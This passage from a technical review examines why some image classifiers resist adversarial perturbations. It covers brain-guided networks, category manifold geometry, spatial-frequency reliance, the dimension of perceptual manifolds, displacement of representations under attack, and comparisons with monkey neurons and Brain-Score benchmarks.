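For example, suppose a network places a cat and a dog 2 units apart, the dog and a bus 6 apart, and the cat and the bus 7 apart. A second network has distances of 10, 35 and 40 for the same pairs. ρ is 1 because the order is the same, even though the second network's distances are much larger. If a third network placed the cat and the bus closest together and the cat and the dog farthest apart, its ranking would be the reverse of the first and ρ would be −1. The same method can compare a network with a brain area, using distances between voxel patterns.

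The unguided network, the two networks with mismatched brain responses and the five weight-decay networks all had similar representations. The guided networks differed from this group, and so did the network that learned to match an untrained predictor, which was no more robust than the other comparison networks. An unusual representation is therefore not enough to make a network robust. This result also partly answers the objection to the transfer test, because matching the untrained predictor changed the representation but did not give the same protection against transferred examples.

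The analysis compares distances between the representations of different photographs, but does not measure how far a photograph's representation moves when an attacker alters the photograph slightly. Two networks could arrange a thousand photographs identically even if, in only one of them, a slight alteration to each photograph could move its representation a long way.

### Guidance by category manifolds

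In 2025, Shao, Ma and colleagues revised the paper to test a more specific explanation and retitled it *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They measured the category manifolds of the human brain areas, which are the sets of responses to images of each category. From early to late areas, the manifolds became smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary. Guided networks acquired these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gains in robustness.

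Smaller manifolds can leave more room between categories. If two round manifolds each have a radius of 1 and their centres are 3 units apart, the gap between them is 1. Reducing each radius to 0.5 widens the gap to 2 without moving the centres. An attacker then has to move a representation farther, on average, to reach the other category.

This helps only if guidance does not also make the layers below amplify small changes to the image more strongly. Measurements on natural photographs do not show whether it does, because the manifold of cat pictures may not contain the slightly altered pictures that an attacker would make.

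The revised paper therefore includes an experiment called manifold guidance, which trains a network only on the arrangement of the brain's category manifolds, not on the response to each image. This was enough to reproduce the rise in robustness from early to late areas, though Shao and colleagues describe the match as qualitative. The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the proposed cause directly. It suggests that much of the detail in the brain recordings may be unnecessary for robustness.

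The brain recordings may not be necessary. A designer could choose compact, well-separated manifolds without using brain data and train a network to produce them. If this worked as well as matching the recordings, the benefit would come from the geometry, and brain data would be only one way to obtain it.

### Do spatial frequencies explain the gain?

Shao (2025), in *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, considered a second explanation alongside category manifolds, that guidance might protect a network by making it rely less on fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves (low spatial frequencies) carry the coarse layout, and narrow waves (high spatial frequencies) carry fine texture. Zhe Li and colleagues had reported in 2023 that neurally aligned networks depend more on low frequencies.

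Subramanian and colleagues reported in 2023 that human object recognition depends on a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which they called the human channel. In a picture 224 pixels wide, patterns at these frequencies repeat every four to eight pixels. Noise disrupts human recognition badly within this band but has little effect outside it.

The 2026 study by Shao and colleagues tested both ideas. To find which frequencies a network relied on, they attacked it with PGD at 4/255 and calculated how the energy of the successful perturbations was spread across frequency bands. Because the perturbation's size is limited, the attack should concentrate on the bands to which the network is most sensitive. They compared this distribution with robustness across the seven guided networks and three of the comparison networks.

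They then trained new networks to favour particular bands, without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the waves in the chosen band intact and shifted the others by random amounts. The shifts preserve the strength of every wave but destroy the edges and shapes that the shifted waves formed together, so the network has to learn from the intact band.

| Cycles per image | Correlation between reliance and robustness | Effect of training a network to favour the band |
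|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | At most a modest gain in robustness |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | Not tested |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 | Lower robustness |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | Not tested |

Reliance on the human channel had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, but training networks to rely on it made them easier to attack, and stronger training made them easier still to attack. Training them to favour both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. The training had changed the networks' frequency use as intended, so the correlation does not reflect a simple causal effect of using that band.

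The results for low frequencies are less clear, because training that favoured them either left robustness about the same or raised it modestly. The largest gains came from strong training on the waves below 3.5 cycles per image, and from a version whose low-frequency range varied from image to image. To compare these directly with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained both versions again from the same kind of pretrained starting point. The network with the varying range shifted its reliance towards low frequencies up to four times as much as the guided networks did, yet was only as robust as the LO-guided network. The network trained on the lowest waves shifted about twice as much and did not outperform any guided network.

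If low frequencies were the main cause, such large shifts should have produced larger gains, though low frequencies may still contribute. A conference abstract for the same project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), states that none of the frequency manipulations improved robustness, whereas the full paper reports modest gains. The full paper also shows that a fairly simple change to the training images can match the robustness of at least one guided network without any brain recordings.

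Shao and colleagues used similarity analysis to compare distances between 1,000 photographs in the new networks with those in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the networks were no closer to the brain than an ordinary network, and the few gains for V1 and V4 were far smaller than those from neural guidance. Favouring a frequency band affects where a network finds information but does not determine which information in that band it uses. The researchers therefore suggest that learning more brain-like representations causes the change in frequency use.

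Their method uses training images to change the frequency preference of a whole network. In the brain, neighbouring neurons prefer different frequencies, and the wiring of the visual system partly fixes these preferences. A network with such constraints built in might behave differently. Zhe Li and colleagues made a network more robust by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of it, but such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker follows, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

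### Standard budgets and stronger attacks

The human-guidance results are hard to compare with other defences. In one summary of the 2024 results, Shao and colleagues averaged accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets of 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011 (about 1.8/255 to 2.8/255), all below the usual 4/255. The 2026 study covers budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 but combines the results into one number, the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. A gain of 12 points at 2/255 alone would raise this area as much as a gain of 2 points at all seven budgets.

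Shao and colleagues describe the differences between guided and comparison networks as prominent at 4/255, so some benefit appears to remain at the standard budget. But they measured this on 50 classes, which are much easier to distinguish than all 1,000. Retinal sampling also looked useful on small sets of classes but gave little protection on the full ImageNet task. No result from these studies is comparable to the 62.1% accuracy of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench under AutoAttack at 4/255.

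Neural guidance is easier to test than several other brain-inspired defences. Once the neural head is removed, the classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no added noise, cleaning step or vote. The most common sources of gradient masking are therefore absent, and PGD can follow the true gradient. AutoAttack, which includes a query-based attack, also ranked the networks in the same order as PGD, so at least part of the measured improvement is probably real.

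These were still standard attacks. A test designed for the method could use many restarts and a margin-based loss, and transfer adversarial examples from one guided network to another. It could also exploit the two-part loss by searching for image changes that alter the predicted class while barely changing the neural head's output. This would show whether the classifier still relies on patterns that the brain data did not constrain. If such changes were easy to find within 4/255, the network would have learned to predict brain activity without gaining the brain's robustness.

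## How the defences change the geometry of representations

Neural guidance made networks more robust as it shrank their category manifolds. Adversarial training kept the representations of an image's altered versions close together from layer to layer. Each result comes from a few networks. Three larger studies cover 18, 48 and 118 networks, and a fourth study compares adversarially trained networks with neurons in a monkey's brain.

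### The dimension of a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues measure how widely the images that a network confidently assigns to one class are spread through the space of all possible images. For an image with D values between 0 and 1, they define the perceptual manifold of class c as

{ x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They collect samples from this set as follows.

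1. Start from pure noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the probability of class c.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

This is similar to a targeted attack without a budget. With about a million samples, they calculate the variance λ along each principal direction and combine the variances into the participation ratio:

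PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the samples have variances of 1, 1 and 1 along three directions, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Manifolds of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
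| Manifolds of an undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Manifolds of an undefended ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

CLIP, which matches images with text, gave similar results. Its manifolds for full-sized pictures had a ratio above 135,000, and the ratio was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

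Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because the number of possible images grows exponentially with dimension. If each independent direction allowed only two distinguishable values, 10 directions would give 1,024 images, and 3,060 would give a number more than 900 digits long.

A second estimate used the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only about 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions. This method gave about 20 dimensions for natural images, 150 for the most robust networks and at least 500 for the undefended one. The network values are lower bounds, because a reliable estimate in so many dimensions would need far more samples.

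Salvatore and colleagues found that, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. They show this relationship in plots but give no correlation coefficient. They found the same trend on ImageNet, using nine classes and a confidence threshold of 0.8.

Most of the samples looked like noise, including those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional manifolds of the more robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples were recognisable for horse, dog and deer, whose manifolds had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

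### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a manifold that extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

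where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre and has to cover only the part of that distance beyond R.

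For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid's dimension d is small, close to the 512 between two random images. When the ellipsoid has full dimension, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only about 11 for the semi-axes they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

Both distances are too large to explain ordinary adversarial examples. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a squared length of only 3. The model also implies that closing the remaining gap in dimension between networks and natural images would help little. Reducing d from 250 to 10 raises the squared distance only from 470 to 510, which makes the distance itself about 4% longer. In this model, dimension therefore cannot explain why the most robust networks are still vulnerable.

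Measurements on real networks raise a similar problem. The average squared distance between the starting noise and the final sample was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 (a distance of about 24) for the lowest-dimensional ones. Yet the most robust of these networks misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, whose changes are no longer than 1.74. An attacker only has to cross the nearest class boundary, whereas the sampler has to reach 90% confidence in one particular class. Starting the sampler from photographs gave slightly shorter distances that ranked the networks similarly, but the two tasks still differ.

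High dimension alone also does not make a classifier fragile, because the decision boundary need not be close to natural photographs. Suppose a classifier labels pictures "bright" or "dark" by their average colour value, and its confidence in "bright" exceeds 90% when the average is above 0.6. The sampler would raise the average of a noise image from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave nearly all its other variation unchanged, so the "bright" manifold would have a participation ratio above 3,000. Yet a photograph with an average of 0.8 would remain "bright" under any attack within 8/255. People would call a similarly wide range of images bright, so the example is compatible with the claim that human and machine dimensions must match.

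### Correlation, sampling and the human comparison

The correlation across the 18 networks does not show that lower dimension causes robustness. One network is undefended and the other 17 use some form of adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. A similar correlation was misleading for the human channel, where training networks to rely on that frequency band made them less robust. A comparable test would lower the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and then attack the network.

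Comparing classes within one network would also hold the training method fixed. Salvatore and colleagues measured the manifold dimension of each class but compared it with the robust accuracy of the whole network. If their explanation is right, attacks should more often make a network misclassify inputs as classes with high-dimensional manifolds.

The sampling method may create part of the correlation. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the undefended network's 3,060. The samples from that network probably differ little from the starting noise, because a few small steps are enough to reach 90% confidence. Reaching high confidence so easily is a weakness in the network, but it would also mean that the participation ratio partly measures how far the sampler had to move, so it and distance are less independent than they appear.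 Repeating the measurement with other kinds of starting images would show how much the result depends on the noise.

The fixed confidence threshold also affects robust and undefended networks differently. On test images they classify correctly, robust networks typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% confidence, while undefended networks often give it at least 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's manifold. Multiplying a two-class network's scores by 3.6 turns a confidence of 65% into 90%, which enlarges the manifold without changing how easy the network is to attack.

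The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent human perception. People also confidently recognise a cat in a drawing, in false colours or under light noise, but CIFAR-10 contains few such images. Strictly speaking, a person's manifold has full dimension, as does that of any network whose output changes continuously, because a clear cat picture remains one after a tiny change to any pixel. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across directions.

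Suppose cat pictures have a variance of 1 in ten directions and none in the other 3,062, giving a ratio of 10. Adding light noise with a variance of 0.001 in those other directions raises the ratio only to about 17, even though the pictures now vary in every direction. A broader sample of human-recognisable images might therefore have a ratio above 10 but still far below 3,060. The gap between 10 and the most robust networks' ratio of 250 is less certain.

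### Accuracy and stability in 48 small networks

A representation can also be stable or unstable under attack, whatever the shape of the perceptual manifold. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits to compare this stability with robust accuracy. Three networks had no defence, and the other 45 were adversarially trained, using three random seeds for each combination of three attacks and five budgets.

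All three attacks take one step along the loss gradient g but scale it differently:

- The fast gradient sign method, or sign attack, changes the image by ε · sign(g).
- The ℓ2 attack changes it by ε · g/‖g‖₂.
- The attack that Ismalej and colleagues label ℓ∞ changes it by ε · g/‖g‖∞.

For the sign and ℓ∞ attacks, ε ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. For the ℓ2 attack it ranged from 0.125 to 2.

The researchers measured representations in the last hidden layer, which has 64 units. Their main measure, normalised displacement, is the average distance an attack moves a representation, divided by the median distance between the representations of two clean images. If the average is 3 and the median is 30, the displacement is 0.1. They calculated it after compressing the representations to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a visualisation method designed to preserve the arrangement of the data.

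When each network faced the attack used in its training, the defences that preserved more accuracy had less stable representations. The ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy, but their representations moved the most. At the largest budget, their displacement averaged 0.233 over all three attacks, the highest of the three defences. Networks trained on the sign attack had the smallest displacement.

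The apparent contradiction comes mainly from the difficulty of the tests. This table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points at the largest budget:

| Training | Attack used in training | Sign attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6 |
| Sign attack | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| ℓ2 attack | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 17.3 | 72.1 |

The ℓ∞ attack is much weaker than the sign attack at the same ε. It changes the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less, in proportion to their gradients. For a gradient of (1, 0.5, 0.1), the sign attack raises the loss by about 1.6ε and the ℓ∞ attack by about 1.26ε. The gap is wider on a real image, where most gradient entries are small. At 8/255, the ℓ∞ attack moved images about a quarter as far in ℓ2 as the sign attack did. The sign attack is the usual single-step attack under an ℓ∞ budget, so readers may take "ℓ∞-trained" to mean a stronger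 defence than these networks received.

When every network faced the sign attack, accuracy and displacement ranked the four groups of networks identically at the three largest budgets. At the largest budget, the displacement was 0.414 for the undefended networks, 0.300 for the ℓ∞-trained ones and 0.206 for those trained on the sign attack, with the ℓ2-trained ones between the last two. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on the attack and suggest that future work match budgets by the actual size of the change.

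Displacement and loss of accuracy rank the defences in the same order, but they do not fall in proportion. Compared with no defence, ℓ∞ training reduced displacement under the sign attack by about 28% and the loss of accuracy by about 16%. The reductions can differ because a short move across a class boundary changes the network's answer, even though a longer move parallel to the boundary would not.

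Neighbourhood recovery, the share of attacked images whose clean original is among the ten nearest clean images in the representation, can be a more misleading measure. Under the sign attack at 16/255, the undefended networks classified only 30% of images correctly, but recovery was 87% in the original 64-dimensional layer and 25% after compression to three dimensions. The measure therefore depends heavily on the compression, and a high value does not show that a network is robust.

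All of these measurements also depend on the attack's strength. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes the existence of vulnerable regions from a particular attack's ability to reach them. A weak attack may barely move a representation that a stronger one would move much farther. Ismalej and colleagues used only single-step attacks, which adversarially trained networks can learn to defeat without becoming robust. Using PGD, larger networks or more complex images might change both rankings.

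### Monkey neurons and robust units

Brain-inspired defences rest partly on the assumption that biological representations are more stable than artificial ones. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by attacking 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral visual stream.

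Nobody can calculate a gradient through a monkey's brain, so the researchers used a network to approximate it:

1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and give it one output for each site, connected at first by random weights.
2. Run PGD on this model to find image changes that should raise or lower a site's activity as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the clean and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
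4. Train the model to predict the recorded responses, and repeat from step 2 the next day.

They continued for six days. Between the second and sixth days, the measured effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold. To compare a site with an artificial unit, they calculated

E[ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ,

where r is the response and σ is its standard deviation across clean images. A value of 1 means that the attack changes the response by as much as it typically varies from one photograph to another.

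The budgets ran from about 1 to 10 in ℓ2. At a budget of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning a single black pixel white, people noticed a difference between the clean and altered images in only 51% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The recording sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an undefended ResNet-50. But units in two networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the sites.

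Some attacks reversed a site's apparent preferences. On average, a change of about 4 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from their favourite categories.

The biological figure is a lower bound because the attack relied on an imperfect model. A better model could find more damaging changes, which would strengthen the conclusion that the artificial units are at least as stable. The comparison is also limited because Guo and colleagues appear to have recorded from only one monkey, and because 100 milliseconds leaves little time for feedback between brain areas.

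Guo and colleagues also measured sites individually, while recognition depends on many neurons together. If a later area averages 100 neurons and an attack shifts one by two standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations. An attacker who has to shift all 100 within the same perturbation budget may be able to move each one only slightly. But small coordinated changes can add up, as they do in a linear classifier. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors across a population of neurons, or that primate vision may be less robust than people assume. They cannot tell from their recordings which explanation is right.

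Neural guidance that matches single neurons may therefore not make units more stable than adversarial training already does. Any additional benefit would have to come from the arrangement of the whole population, which is consistent with the finding that category manifolds alone reproduced the pattern of robustness across brain areas. Adversarial training may itself make networks more brain-like. When Guo and colleagues compared models for their experiment, a network adversarially trained with a budget of 2 matched the monkey's responses best on all three criteria.

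### Brain-likeness across 118 models

If resembling the brain generally made networks robust, more brain-like networks should be more robust across many designs. Hoak and colleagues compared AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet with scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares vision models with brains and behaviour. They used small ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 so that enough models kept some accuracy to compare. The largest is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

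| Average score | What the benchmarks test | Variance in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Match to recordings from the visual cortex | Up to 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | Match to human responses | 7.1% | Smallest only |
| Engineering | Accuracy on distorted or unusual images | Up to 27% | Two smallest |

An explained variance of 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, and 27% to about 0.52. Average brain-likeness was therefore a poor predictor of robustness, and performance on distorted images was a better one. The 2020 study behind VOneNet found a much higher correlation of 0.85, but it used only 30 networks and compared them with V1 alone. Hoak and colleagues averaged over several brain areas and excluded the VOne models from their sample.

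Individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Two of the best measure how well a model predicts V1 and V2 responses to textures, and the others test shape bias with composite images. Hoak and colleagues' conclusion describes these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but a higher score on the composite images means a stronger preference for shape. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

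Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, one for each benchmark at each budget. Even if no benchmark were related to robustness, we would expect about 16 correlations to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The best predictors form a coherent group, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they still need testing on new models. Many of the 118 models share designs or training methods, so they are not fully independent evidence.

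### Defences without comparable measurements

Measures computed on attacked images have the most direct link to robustness. Displacement tracked accuracy across networks given the same attack. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues found a similar link with manifold capacity, the number of category manifolds per feature that flat boundaries can separate. Capacity in the last layer before classification tracked accuracy across an undefended network, an adversarially trained one and two VOneNets, at ℓ∞ budgets up to 1/255. This is partly expected, because the final layer can classify attacked images correctly only if their manifolds remain separable.

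Similarity analysis and average brain-likeness can mislead because they mostly describe how a network responds to unattacked images. Perceptual manifolds cover a much wider range of images, but so far their dimension has tracked robustness only among adversarially trained networks. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that mask gradients because sampling them would take too much computation. They did not measure Lipschitz-bounded networks, randomised smoothing, diffusion purifiers, VOneNets, the multi-resolution ensemble or neurally guided networks. The studies that measured category manifolds in some of these defences used different images, layers and budgets, so their values cannot replace the missing measurements.

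A Lipschitz-bounded network would be a particularly useful test case because it has usable gradients, needs no adversarial training and guarantees a minimum distance between certified images and the class boundary. If its perceptual manifolds had almost full dimension, robustness at that distance would not require low dimension. The sampler would need a different confidence threshold, however, because a margin of 0.34, like that of the 1-Lipschitz network described earlier, gives the winning class at most 58% probability unless the designer rescales the scores.
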